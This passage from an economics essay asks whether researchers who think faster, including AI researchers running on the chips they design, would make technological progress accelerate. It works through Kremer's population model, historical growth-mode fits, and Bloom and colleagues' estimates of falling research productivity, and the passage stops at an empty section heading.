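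The combined equation suggests that Yudkowsky and Hanson are each right about a different prediction. If s rises, discovery immediately speeds up whatever φ is, unless research consists entirely of waiting. Yudkowsky therefore has a strong case that engineers who thought much faster would improve chips faster than the old trend. The two imaginary economies show that φ and θ determine whether progress would then keep accelerating, so Hanson is right to ask for evidence about them.

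### What it would take to formalise the argument

Yudkowsky proposed three steps for turning such disagreements into something people could check:

1. Each side writes its view as a set of growth curves that relate investment to results, such as the amount of research needed to double chip speed. It then says which historical observations rule out which curves, and how irregular it allows the curves to be.
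2. Someone puts the rival views into a common model and makes a table of which assumptions lead to which outcomes. The table also lists the observations that each side considers a problem for the other.
3. Someone assigns probabilities to the possible combinations of curves, favouring simple and regular ones, and updates these probabilities on the historical evidence. They then check how much the forecast changes when they alter or remove parts of the model.

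He didn't want anyone to look for the single best-fitting curve, because history is too uncertain. For instance, nobody knows exactly how hard it was for natural selection to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans. He thought even a successful model would answer only a few yes-or-no questions, not give precise growth rates. He believed that history already rules out most regular curves that would prevent an intelligence explosion, but his paper proposes the calculation without carrying it out.

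For the combined equation, both sides would need to give ranges for φ, λ, η and θ, and for the share of research that has to wait. They would also need data in which these numbers have different effects. Suppose someone considers the hard-problems and duplicated-work economies equally likely. A century of steady 2% growth would leave the odds at 50:50, because both predict it equally well. The model's forecast for researchers running on computers would then be split evenly between slow linear growth and an infinite explosion, only because the starting odds were even. If the number of researchers suddenly doubled and growth rose to only about 2.4%, the odds would shift heavily towards duplicated work. But we would still need a separate estimate of how much research has to wait, because thinking speeds would not have changed.

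## What thousands of years of growth show

Modern growth has been too steady to estimate the exponents separately, but the longer record includes much bigger changes. The world has more than a thousand times as many people as it had at the end of the last ice age, and the growth rate has risen many times over. Rising seas also cut several populations off from the rest of humanity for thousands of years. The records are poor, so it matters how wrong they could be without changing each conclusion.

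### How more people could speed up growth

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) gives the best-known explanation of this history, which combines two ideas. The first is that twice as many people find twice as many inventions, which everyone can then use. The second comes from Thomas Malthus, who thought that better technology would increase the population until people were as poor as before. *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) describes the expected result as a larger but not significantly richer population.

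The derivation takes five steps:

1. Output is A p^α, where A is technology and p is population. The amount of land is fixed, so extra workers add less and less, and α is below 1.
2. Income per person is therefore A p^(α−1), which falls as the population grows.
3. The population grows until income reaches subsistence level, so p is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). If α is two thirds, 1% better technology supports 3% more people.
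4. Technology grows at the rate gp, where g is each person's contribution to its growth rate.
5. The population therefore grows at the rate gp/(1−α).

Doubling the population doubles its growth rate, which makes growth hyperbolic. In the idea production function, Kremer's fourth step sets λ and φ to 1, but growth can accelerate with lower values. If 1% better technology brings 3% more people, the total feedback exponent is φ + 3λ. With λ at 1, growth accelerates whenever φ is above −2, even if each discovery makes the next considerably harder.

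This feedback doesn't last forever. In Kremer's fuller model, the population can grow only so fast, so technology eventually improves faster than the population grows, and incomes rise. Richer people then have fewer children. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that this fall in fertility, together with growth theory, explains both the acceleration of the past 10,000 years and the steady growth of income per person in leading economies over the past 150 years.

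Kremer also combined the two periods to estimate both exponents. He assumed that modern technology grows by 2% a year while the population grows by 1%, which makes λ/(1−φ) equal to 2. He also assumed that population growth was once proportional to population. These assumptions give λ = 1.2 and φ = 0.4. But with the US ratio of 0.27, acceleration requires 3.7% more researchers for each 1% improvement in technology, and in the example that improvement brings only 3% more people.

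The 3% figure assumes that land accounts for a third of output, a share Kremer calls generous. If land's share was a tenth, and farmers also added capital as output grew, 1% better technology would support 10% more people and growth would accelerate easily. The model's main prediction therefore depends on land's share of output in ancient farming, as well as on the research exponents.

### A million years of population figures

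Kremer tested the model on estimates of world population going back to 1,000,000 BC. The doubling times in the table follow from his growth rates.

| Period | Population growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC | Less than 0.00073% | More than 95,000 years |
| 10,000 BC to AD 1 | 0.037% | 1,900 years |
| AD 1 to 1600 | 0.073% | 950 years |
| 1960s | 2.0% | 34 years |

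Across 37 periods, each extra billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more annual population growth, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through the origin, as the model predicts. If technology had advanced at a constant rate regardless of population, the slope would have been zero. The line accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates, or 62% when longer periods are given more weight. For the 1980s, at the end of the record, it predicts growth of 2.3% a year, but the population grew by only 1.8%. Kremer attributes the gap to higher incomes and lower fertility.

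As in the modern data, other things may have risen along with population. Kremer found that the calendar year explained almost nothing, but that some exponential functions of the year could replace population in the regression. He thought few economic variables had grown that way for so long.

The regression also can't separate λ from φ. The pattern would look the same if population had no effect on discovery (λ = 0) and φ were about 4, an extreme version of the component view. Kremer rejected this because technology roughly doubled after the Second World War, and with φ at 4 its growth rate would have risen eightfold. He conceded that φ might have been 4 until recently and then dropped below 1, but he thought this less plausible than a model in which research needs people.

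Weitzman's model gives a reason to expect such a drop once people have more combinations than they can afford to test. In an example from *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, the number of new pairs jumps from 1.6 million in one round to 153 million in the next. The entire US economy of 2020 could pay for only 21 million tests a year at $1 million each. Population figures alone can't distinguish this history from Kremer's.

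### Regions separated by rising seas

When the ice melted around 10,000 BC, the sea flooded land bridges and almost ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. Kremer treats this as a natural experiment. If the regions started with similar technology and population densities, the larger ones had more people, so their technology should have advanced faster. That faster progress should then have allowed them to support more people per square kilometre.

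| Region | Land, million km² | People per km² around 1500 | People per km² in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38.4 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

Kremer ranks four regions' technology in the same order as their land area. The Old World came first, followed by the Americas with their farming and cities, then the hunters and gatherers of Australia, and finally Tasmania, which lacked Australian tools such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower. A fifth and smallest region, Flinders Island, had about 680 square kilometres of land, and its last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. If every ranking were equally likely, the chance of this one would be 1 in 24 for the four regions, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island.

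The densities are a harder test, and the model fits them only in part. Kremer chose the value of g/(1−α) that matches the Old World, so only the other rows test the model. It does fairly well for Australia and Tasmania but predicts less than a sixth of the actual density in the Americas. The value he needed is also more than six times the slope he found in the population figures. He suggests that errors in the ancient population estimates or differences in land quality may be partly responsible, but that the model may also be too simple.

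The comparison is evidence against a pure form of the component view, in which discovery depends only on the existing pool of components. If that were true, regions that started with the same tools would have advanced at the same rate, however many people they had. But a larger population that makes more inventions also ends up with more components. After several thousand years, the Old World had both more inventors and more things to combine, and its size alone isn't enough to determine how much each contributed. A large continent also has more kinds of plants, animals and minerals, which would help its inhabitants even if their number had no effect.

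Ancient Britain shows the same difficulty. After the sea cut it off from the continent around 5500 BC, it fell behind the rest of Europe. Immigrants then brought farming around 4000 BC and metalworking around 2300 BC. They increased the population as well as bringing new techniques, so both views can explain why technology improved.

### Population size and tools

Tasmanians also lost technology. Archaeologists have found bone tools from an earlier period, but the islanders later stopped making them. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich explained this with a model in which everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most people do worse than their model, but a few do better, and a larger group is more likely to include someone exceptional. The average skill changes in each generation by:

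−L + b(0.577 + ln N)

Here N is the number of learners, L is the typical loss in copying, and b measures how much learners' results vary. The group needs about 1,700 people to maintain the skill if L is eight times b, and about 4,550 if L is nine times b. Harder skills therefore disappear first when a group becomes small or isolated.

Critics doubted both the example and the model. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued that the Tasmanians' simple tools were adequate for the way they lived. In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Krist Vaesen and colleagues objected that people in many traditional societies learn mainly from their parents. If children don't seek out the best toolmaker, they gain much less from a larger population.

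Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared ten societies in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010). Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 types of tool for fishing and gathering seafood, while Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. Hawaii therefore had 250 times as many people and about five and a half times as many types. Larger populations tended to have more types, but there were large exceptions, such as the Trobriand Islands, with 8,000 people and 19 types, and Yap, with fewer than 5,000 people and 43 types. Because there are only ten societies, Hawaii also has a lot of influence on the trend.

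Mark Collard and colleagues found no such relationship among hunter-gatherers living mostly on continents, whose toolkits depended more on the risk of running out of food. Kline and Boyd replied that continental groups can borrow from their neighbours, so a group's own population is a poor measure of how many people it learns from. This is reasonable, but it also means that access to other people's tools may matter as much as the number of inventors.

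Researchers can change group size in the laboratory while keeping the environment fixed. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) had groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 people make arrowheads and fishing nets in a computer game. Larger groups preserved the designs better, improved them more often and were more likely to keep making both. But when Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen (2010) asked people to build paper aeroplanes, seeing more people's designs brought no clear advantage. Perhaps a paper aeroplane is simple enough to learn from one example, in which case group size would matter mainly for harder tasks.

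In another experiment, Derex and Boyd (2016) found that partly connected groups developed more complex virtual medicines than fully connected groups. Members of fully connected groups quickly copied the same solution, while members of partly connected groups found different solutions that they could later combine. This supports the component view, because group size stayed the same and only the variety of ideas changed. It also shows one way λ could be low, since extra researchers add less when they all pursue the same idea. However, these experiments lasted minutes or hours, so we can't use them to estimate λ for a civilisation.

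### One long acceleration or a few jumps

Kremer's model implies that growth accelerated continuously. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) divides history into long periods of steady growth separated by occasional jumps. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) again models continuous acceleration but adds random shocks, so an epidemic, for example, might delay later inventions by centuries.

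| | Hanson | Roodman |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern | Three exponential modes | The growth rate rises with the 0.55 power of world output, with random shocks |
| Doubling times | 224,000 years for hunting, 909 for farming and 6.3 for industry | Without shocks, each doubling takes about 68% as long as the last |
| Fit | An average error of 1.7%, against 10% for a simple hyperbola | Most observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions |
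| If the pattern continues | The next mode doubles output about every one to two weeks | Output becomes infinite, with 2047 as the median date |

Hanson's industrial doubling time is much shorter than the roughly 15 years he gives for the economy around 2000, because his model treats the move from farming to industry as a long transition, still under way at that time. He suggests that a new growth mode may become possible only when the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology.

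Roodman's figure of 0.55 means that doubling world output raises its growth rate by 46%. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019. Without shocks, the next doubling would take 13 years and the one after that about nine, and infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 years. The full model's median date for infinite output is even earlier. Roodman takes the result as a sign that growth may be less stable than the past two centuries suggest. He doesn't expect infinite output, which would break the laws of physics.

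Recent growth doesn't fit the continuous version well. *Hyperbolic growth*, an essay by Christiano, lists how long world output took to double. The doubling that ended in 1765 took about 200 years, and the one that ended in 1975 took 15. The next took 20 years, but it would have taken less than 15 if growth had followed a hyperbola.

The fits are hard to compare. Hanson's model has more adjustable numbers than a simple hyperbola, so it should fit better even if history was hyperbolic. The data series also share weaknesses. Kremer took most of his early figures from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. DeLong (1998) used Kremer's population figures to build the output series that Hanson adapted. Where DeLong lacked income data, he inferred income from population growth, so if the population figures accelerate, the output figures will too. According to What We Owe the Future's *How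 have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), the economist Angus Maddison's widely used series also relies heavily on the atlas for the period before 1500.

Ben Garfinkel investigated these sources in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). As far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates from 10,000 BC to 400 BC came from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He concluded that growth clearly rose around the Industrial Revolution, but that there was almost no evidence that this rise continued an older hyperbolic trend. When he fitted a version of the equation to population data up to 1700, the exponent was somewhere between −0.2 and 0.5. An exponent of zero would mean exponential growth, so the data couldn't rule out exponential growth, even taken at face value.

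A modest error in one population estimate can reverse the apparent acceleration. In Kremer's figures, the population was 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500, so average growth rose from 0.037% a year before AD 1 to 0.061% afterwards. If the population in AD 1 was instead 255 million, 50% more than Kremer's figure, growth fell from 0.042% to 0.034%.

In a reply to Garfinkel, Christiano agreed that this part of the record was probably too noisy to use, but he thought that removing it made little difference to the question. Growth also accelerated between 1500 and 2000, when the data are better, and three separate exponentials fit that period badly. He also considered continuous but irregular acceleration simpler than a model with two special jumps. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting several centuries needn't look like a sum of exponentials. He added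 that potatoes and maize from the Americas may have caused much of the population growth after 1500, in which case that growth would be a poor guide to any underlying trend.

Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether the growth rate was proportional to the size of the economy, an exponent of 1, whereas any exponent above zero gives acceleration. But he was open to jumps, because his own model, fitted to data up to 1700, gave only about a 10% chance that output would be as high as it was in 1820. He also pointed out that jumps don't imply steady growth in future, since another jump could follow. In *A note on historical economic growth*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky calls the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration.

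Smooth acceleration would suggest a continuous feedback, such as the one between population and ideas, while jumps would suggest that particular changes mattered more, such as new crops, energy sources or ways of sharing knowledge. We can't tell from the data which happened, though Romer's calculation shows that growth must have risen at some point. Garfinkel also objects that innovation may have driven less of premodern growth than Kremer's model assumes. Farmers could feed more people by clearing land or planting crops that others already grew. Population growth would then be a poor measure of how fast people were making discoveries.

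### Faster growth with the same brains

Population growth rose more than 2,700-fold between the late Stone Age and the 1960s, but people's brains probably changed little. *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* notes that technology advanced extremely slowly for almost all of the roughly 200,000 years that anatomically modern humans have existed. Even if fully modern brains are only about 40,000 years old, which is disputed, progress was very limited for tens of thousands of years after they appeared.

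This argument is strongest for the period since farming began. Garfinkel thinks human evolution may have been the main source of growth for much of the time before then. According to Roots of Progress, some of the oldest toolmaking techniques produced 10 millimetres of cutting edge per gram of stone and some of the most advanced produced 25, but the first toolmakers lived millions of years before our species and had different brains.

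Growth has accelerated since farming began, even though neurons have not become faster, so acceleration doesn't require faster thinking. But we can't infer from this history how much faster thinking would speed up discovery, because thinking speed, s in the combined equation, has been 1 throughout. The historical record would look the same whether doubling s doubled the rate of discovery or raised it by 5%.

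In Kremer's model, if everyone had always thought twice as fast and never had to wait for anything, g would have been twice as high. Every growth rate would have doubled, and the same history would have taken half as long. In reality, crops and children would still have needed time to grow, and we can't tell from the population record how close people would have come to halving the time.

People can also accumulate thoughts more effectively without thinking faster. Before writing, a long chain of reasoning lasted only if someone remembered it, and Roots of Progress suggests that people may have invented and lost better tools many times. With writing, someone can continue a calculation or correct a theory centuries after its author died. Writing therefore allows work with much greater serial depth than one person could complete, and fewer components are lost. Printing lets many more people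 start from the same results, which may raise φ. It may also raise λ by showing researchers what others have already done.

The effects of writing and printing are hard to see in the population figures. Writing appeared in Mesopotamia shortly before 3000 BC. In Kremer's table, growth was 0.069% a year in the thousand years before 3000 BC, then 0.066% and 0.062% in the next two millennia. It doubled only after 1000 BC. If these figures are roughly right, writing didn't quickly raise growth, perhaps because so few people could read. Gutenberg introduced movable-type printing to Europe in the 1400s, and growth rose from 0.19% a year in that century to 0.25% in the next. But the population was also recovering from the Black Death.

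Roots of Progress credits printing with helping to create the scientific culture that had developed in Europe by 1600. Hanson reports that the number of scientific journals doubled roughly every 30 years from 1650 to 1750 and every 15 years after that, although world output still took around a century to double in 1750. He suggests, with little confidence, that industrial growth came from networks of specialists who could share knowledge in writing instead of relying on the slow spread of seeds and tools. These specialists thought no faster than farmers, but they could learn within months what someone in another country had found.

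## What a century of rising research effort shows

Population is only a rough guide to how many people were looking for new technology before the 20th century. For the 1930s onwards, economists can use records of US research spending. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues compared research effort with progress in the whole economy and in several technologies, and found that effort had risen steeply almost everywhere while growth rates had not. Jones had made the same comparison in 1995 to argue against Romer's model.

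### How to count researchers

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the research effort behind it. Research productivity would stay constant if φ were 1, as Romer assumed.

Research effort here is research spending divided by the average income of a highly educated worker. In *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, Clancy gives the example of an industry that spends $20 million on research in 1950, when a scientist earns $20,000, and so has 1,000 "effective" researchers. If it spends $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earns $80,000, it still has 1,000. The true headcount is lower because some of the money pays for equipment and materials.

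Wages rise as an economy grows, so a constant number of researchers costs more each year. Without the adjustment for wages, research productivity would seem to fall even in Romer's model. The adjustment also gives less weight to less talented researchers, if firms pay them less.

### Chips, crops, medicine and firms

In the 2017 version of the paper, Bloom and colleagues added up the semiconductor research of 30 chip firms and 11 equipment makers. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip grew by a steady 35% a year, while research effort rose 18-fold, or 6.8% a year. Research productivity therefore fell 18-fold. The estimated fall was eightfold when they counted each firm's research in proportion to its share of semiconductor patents, and 26-fold when they counted research more broadly.

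For Intel alone, the fall was 347-fold. The blog Nintil raises the possibility that some companies got worse at research. But Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so most of this figure reflects Intel's growth from a tiny firm into a very large one. The industry total is a better guide, because Intel's early chips relied on far more research than Intel paid for.

For medicine, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" compares the years of life saved by better treatment with the number of clinical trials. In 1985, each cancer trial corresponded to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006, the figure was just over one. But it had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, and when all publications are counted instead of trials, the productivity of cancer research fell by a factor of only 1.2 between 1975 and 2006. The result depends heavily on which input is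 counted, and neither trials nor papers measure research effort as directly as spending does.

They also studied publicly traded US firms. Among the 149 firms they could follow across four decades, research effort rose 14-fold and research productivity, measured by sales growth, fell 40-fold. A firm's sales can grow for many reasons besides research, such as a larger market. Clancy reports that other researchers found similar declines among firms in China and Germany.

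Across the US economy, research effort rose 23-fold after the 1930s and research productivity fell 41-fold. Slower productivity growth accounts for less than a factor of two of that fall, and the rise in effort accounts for the rest. At this rate, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same pace.

### From research productivity to φ

With λ set to 1, the idea production function makes research productivity equal to δA^(φ−1). If technology grows at g% a year, research productivity therefore falls by (1 − φ)g% a year, which gives:

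φ = 1 − (yearly fall in research productivity) / (yearly growth of technology)

For chips, φ is 1 − 6.8/35, or about 0.8. For the whole economy, productivity grew by slightly more than 1.5% a year while research productivity fell by 5.3%, so φ is about −2.4. The values of φ in the table come from Bloom and colleagues' estimates of 1 − φ. The ranges for crops come from two ways of counting research.

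| | Yearly fall in research productivity | 1 − φ | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 6.8% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| US economy | 5.3% | 3.4 | −2.4 |
| Corn | 6.2% to 9.9% | 4.5 to 7.2 | −3.5 to −6.2 |
| Soybeans | 4.4% to 7.3% | 3.8 to 6.3 | −2.8 to −5.3 |
| Wheat | 3.3% to 6.1% | 3.7 to 6.8 | −2.7 to −5.8 |
| Cotton | 3.4% fall to 1.3% rise | 2.5 to −0.9 | −1.5 to 1.9 |
| Listed firms (sales) | 11.1% | 1.1 | −0.1 |

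Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy, yet chips have a much higher φ because they improved so much more. Each doubling of chip density lowered research productivity by about 13%, whereas a doubling of the economy's productivity would lower it by about 90%. Bloom and colleagues think demand for better chips was so strong that firms kept expanding their research anyway.

Some of these estimates depend heavily on how research is counted. For cotton, one count gives a φ of −1.5 and the other gives 1.9, which would make growth explosive even without more researchers, so neither deserves much weight. The estimate for chips is much more robust, since the narrow and broad counts give values of φ between about 0.78 and 0.86.

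The results also depend on λ. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.75 raises φ to 0.85 for chips and roughly −1.6 for the economy. Bloom and colleagues prefer 1, partly because researchers may get in each other's way less when their number rises gradually than when it doubles in a year.

### What counts as harder

If each idea adds a fixed number of transistors to a chip instead of a fixed percentage, the research productivity of chip designers rose 64,000-fold between 1971 and 2014, according to Guzey, Rischel and colleagues in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*. Both calculations use the same transistor counts and differ only in how they define an idea.

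Clancy illustrates the dispute with corn. Between 1980 and 2008, US agricultural research stayed roughly constant and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre each year. Yields started at around 100 bushels, so as they rose, the same annual gain went from 1.5% growth to 1%. Ideas therefore appear harder to find if progress is measured in percentage growth, but not if it is measured in bushels.

In the idea production function, φ is 0 when constant research produces constant absolute gains. One side therefore says that ideas get harder to find when φ is below 0, and the other when it is below 1. For chips, φ is 0.8, so each researcher added more transistors per year but raised the count by a smaller percentage. In the US economy, ideas got harder to find by either standard. Productivity roughly tripled while percentage growth per researcher fell 41-fold, so the absolute gain per researcher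 fell more than tenfold.

Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might have been a more accurate title. In a brief comment on the 2017 version, Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asked why percentage growth should be the benchmark. Percentage growth is the right benchmark for deciding whether technology accelerates, but it is less useful for judging whether scientists have run out of ideas.

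Guzey and colleagues' stronger complaint is that Bloom and colleagues measure progress inconsistently, using percentages for chips and crops but years of life for medicine. Bloom and colleagues use years because life expectancy tends to rise in a straight line. But if researchers choose a unit in which progress has been steady, any increase in research effort will look like a fall in research productivity. This is a good reason not to compare the medical results with the others, and Bloom and colleagues don't calculate a φ for medicine.

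### Why each researcher might achieve less

The simplest explanation is that people solve the easy problems first. The economist Benjamin Jones proposed another, that researchers have more to learn before they can start, even if the problems are no harder. His *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (2004) describes how Ted Hoff at Intel had the idea for the microprocessor and designed its architecture with two colleagues. None of them knew how to turn it into a working chip, so they needed a fourth specialist, Federico Faggin.

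In Benjamin Jones's model, people who want to invent choose how broad a field to master. As knowledge accumulates, they study for longer, specialise more narrowly and depend more on teams. Jones linked the ages of 55,000 inventors to their patents. Each decade, the age at first invention rose by 0.6 years, US team size by 17% and specialisation by 6%. The model also predicts that inventors in fields with more to learn don't study for longer than inventors in other fields, because they specialise more instead. The data fit this less obvious prediction too.

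These trends are too small to explain most of the fall in research productivity. Teams growing 17% per decade would roughly double in size between 1971 and 2014, while research productivity in chips fell 18-fold. But any part of the fall that is due to the burden of knowledge might not apply to other kinds of researcher. Someone who could learn ten times as fast, or copy what a colleague knew, would reach the frontier much sooner, so the φ estimated from human research would be too low for them.

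Society may also be using its researchers badly. Bloom and colleagues suggest that established firms may do more research just to defend their market position, or that the United States may have neglected basic science. Clancy adds an ageing scientific workforce and the growing importance of citations in scientists' careers as possible causes. He also cites evidence that new papers take longer to displace the most-cited old ones in larger fields. If crowding makes new ideas harder to notice, the problem is a low λ rather than a low φ, and adding researchers would make it worse.

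Finally, the output figures may mismeasure technological progress. According to Clancy, one analysis attributes part of the US productivity slowdown since 2000 to people spending more on services and moving house less often, neither of which has much to do with technology. Transistor counts also leave out the improvements chip engineers made in energy efficiency. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that the input figures could be misleading too, if early records missed more of the research than later ones.

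But no plausible error could restore Romer's φ of 1. With that value, a 23-fold rise in research would have raised US growth to about 35% a year. Errors matter more for the sign of φ. If λ is 1, φ is positive if technology grew faster than research effort, which grew 4.3% a year for the US economy. For technology to have grown that fast, the official figures would have to leave out well over half of all technological progress.

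### New technologies in place of old ones

Guzey and colleagues object that studying one narrow technology reveals little about technology in general. People who wanted to travel faster eventually stopped breeding horses and built cars. A century ago, someone studying computation would have measured mechanical gears or electromechanical relays. They could have found that each improvement took more work than the last, without knowing that transistors were coming. New technologies may also be getting easier to find, because inventors have more tools and knowledge to draw on.

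This is close to the component view, and the case studies can't refute it. Bloom and colleagues therefore rely on broader measures. Their medical figures include successive kinds of treatment, their firm-level figures cover companies that can switch to whatever technology is most profitable, and total factor productivity should capture the gains from new industries. All three measures show falling research productivity.

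The broad measures can't rule out the Schumpeterian models, in which the number of researchers per product stays constant. The case studies provide evidence against those models, since research on chips and on most of the crops rose a great deal. Together, the two kinds of evidence leave only a small gap, which is that research productivity might be constant for inventing new kinds of product if all the extra researchers had gone into improving old ones. Bloom and colleagues see no reason why a growing economy would divide its researchers that way.

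### Ideas or growth

*Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* accepts the figures but not the explanation that ideas are getting harder to find. The essay compares the economy to a car that needs more and more fuel to keep accelerating. The engine may be losing power, or the car may have reached a hill or a rougher road. Similarly, inventors may be as productive as ever while regulation or habit stops people from using what they invent.

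Suppose that output per unit of input is A^σ instead of A, so that σ measures how strongly ideas raise output. Steady growth then equals σλn/(1−φ), and a long trend determines only the value of this expression, not σ and φ separately. For example, a φ of −2.4 with σ at 1 would produce the same growth as a φ of −0.7 with σ at 0.5. If σ is constant, the difference is only one of units, like the choice between Elo points and computing efficiency. If σ has fallen over time, the difference matters, because Bloom and colleagues would then have attributed to φ a problem that arose after the research was finished.

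Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years. Patents per unit of research input rose, and the link between a firm's patent growth and its productivity growth stayed fairly steady. But the growth that remained after they accounted for patents declined. They conclude that innovation contributes as much to growth as it did four decades ago.

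Their data cover far more firms than the stock-market sample, and are strong evidence that firms' patenting didn't become less productive. It's less clear whether this is true of invention, because firms may have started to patent smaller improvements or to split one invention into several patents. A 2025 version of the paper reports little sign of a general decline in high-quality patenting, which partly answers this concern. But Benjamin Jones cites older studies in which patents per researcher were falling, so the trend's direction seems to depend on the period.

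The two papers also define an idea differently. Bloom and colleagues define it as a fixed percentage improvement, so less growth per researcher means fewer ideas per researcher, while Fort and colleagues count each patent as an idea. A country could therefore have more patents and less growth per researcher at the same time.

The magazine Asterisk suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell rather than harder to find. According to EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, if the problem is only that each researcher achieves less than before, an enormous number of AI researchers could make up for it. If the main obstacle is something else, such as selling ideas, they would add much less to growth than their number suggests.

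Researchers also disagree about whether science is becoming less disruptive. The CD index counts a paper as disruptive if later papers cite it without also citing the work it built on. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026) lists studies that found a decline, including one of 2.9 million US patents from 1977 to 2005. According to *Below the Surface* (2026), critics especially dispute the size of the decline, and they also question whether the index is valid. Works with no recorded references can seem highly disruptive because the index has no earlier work to check later citations against. *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) defends the finding against this objection.

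Even if the decline is real, we can't infer φ from it. The average paper could be less disruptive because discoveries are harder to make, or because scientists feel pressure to publish minor results. Other indicators are mixed. Clancy reports that papers per author were stable through the 20th century and have since risen slightly, while the share of Nobel Prizes for work from the preceding 20 years fell from nearly 90% before the 1970s to about half. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) counts at least five measures of research productivity that don't rise and fall together.

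### Engineers who run on their own chips

These estimates let us test Yudkowsky's claim that any smooth curve of rising difficulty that fits Moore's law implies an explosion once the researchers run on the chips. As before, thinking speed that rises in proportion to technology adds 1 to φ, so growth accelerates only if the original φ is above 0. With λ at 1, this requires technology to have grown faster than research effort while the researchers were human.

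Chips pass easily because their density grew about five times as fast as research effort, but the US economy fails because its productivity grew only about a third as fast as research effort. The table is based on the assumption that the number of researchers stops growing when their thinking speed starts to follow technology.

| | Chips | US economy |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 35% a year | 1.5% a year |
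| φ | 0.8 | −2.4 |
| Total feedback exponent | 1.8 | −1.4 |
| First doubling | 18 months | About 120 years |
| Second doubling | 11 months | More than 600 years |
| Outcome in the equation | Infinity after 43 months | Growth fades |

For chips, the conclusion holds despite large errors in the data. Even the Intel-only figures give a φ of about 0.6. The conclusion also holds if thinking speed rises more slowly than density, as it might, because extra transistors don't automatically make a processor faster at steps that must happen in sequence. Thinking speed only has to rise by more than 0.2% for each 1% increase in density.

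Help from outside the industry is a more serious complication. Advances in materials science and faster computers raised chip engineers' measured productivity. If this outside help didn't speed up along with the engineers, φ would be lower than 0.8. But φ would fall to 0 only if outside help had raised their productivity by about 28% a year for four decades. The calculation also assumes that no step involves unavoidable waiting, which would stop growth from reaching infinity.

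The word "any" is the hardest part of Yudkowsky's claim to defend. The calculation treats φ as constant, but a smooth curve can get steeper. Cancer research, for example, became more productive for about a decade and then much less so. If chips became five times as sensitive to past progress, so that 1 − φ rose from 0.2 to 1, running the engineers on them would produce only exponential growth. Moore's law can't rule this out, because it describes only the densities that engineers have already reached. The data do support the weaker claim that chip progress would accelerate if the difficulty kept rising as it has so far.

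For the whole economy, the feedback through thinking speed would raise long-run growth from about 1.3% to 1.8% a year if research effort kept growing at 4.3% a year. But researchers in every field could run on the same chips, and chips improve much faster than the economy. If the researchers' thinking speed rose by 35% a year and their work never had to wait for anything else, economic growth would climb towards 35/3.4, or about 10% a year, even with a constant number of researchers.

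## How far more researchers can replace time

Most of the estimates for chips and the economy set λ to 1, which means that ten researchers make discoveries as fast as one researcher working ten times as fast. If λ is lower, speeding researchers up helps more than adding more of them. At λ = 0.5, ten times as many researchers make discoveries about 3.2 times as fast, while the original researchers working at ten times their usual speed would make them up to ten times as fast. Matching that with more researchers alone would take a hundred times as many.

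λ also determines the price of finishing early. Suppose a project requires a fixed amount of progress and technology barely changes while it runs. Its duration is then proportional to 1/N^λ, so halving the time takes 2^(1/λ) times as many researchers, each working for half as long. At λ = 0.5, that means four times as many people and twice the wage bill.

| λ | Progress from ten times as many researchers | Researchers needed for ten times the progress | Wage bill if the project takes half as long |
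|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 10 times as many | Unchanged |
| 0.75 | 5.6 times | 22 times as many | 1.3 times |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 100 times as many | 2 times |
| 0.2 | 1.6 times | 100,000 times as many | 16 times |

Unavoidable waiting can make hiring more researchers better than having them think faster. If waiting takes up a tenth of a project, researchers who think ten times as fast make only 5.3 times as much progress, and hiring ten times as many would do better if λ were above 0.72. If waiting takes up half the project, hiring does better whenever λ is above 0.26.

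### Estimates of λ

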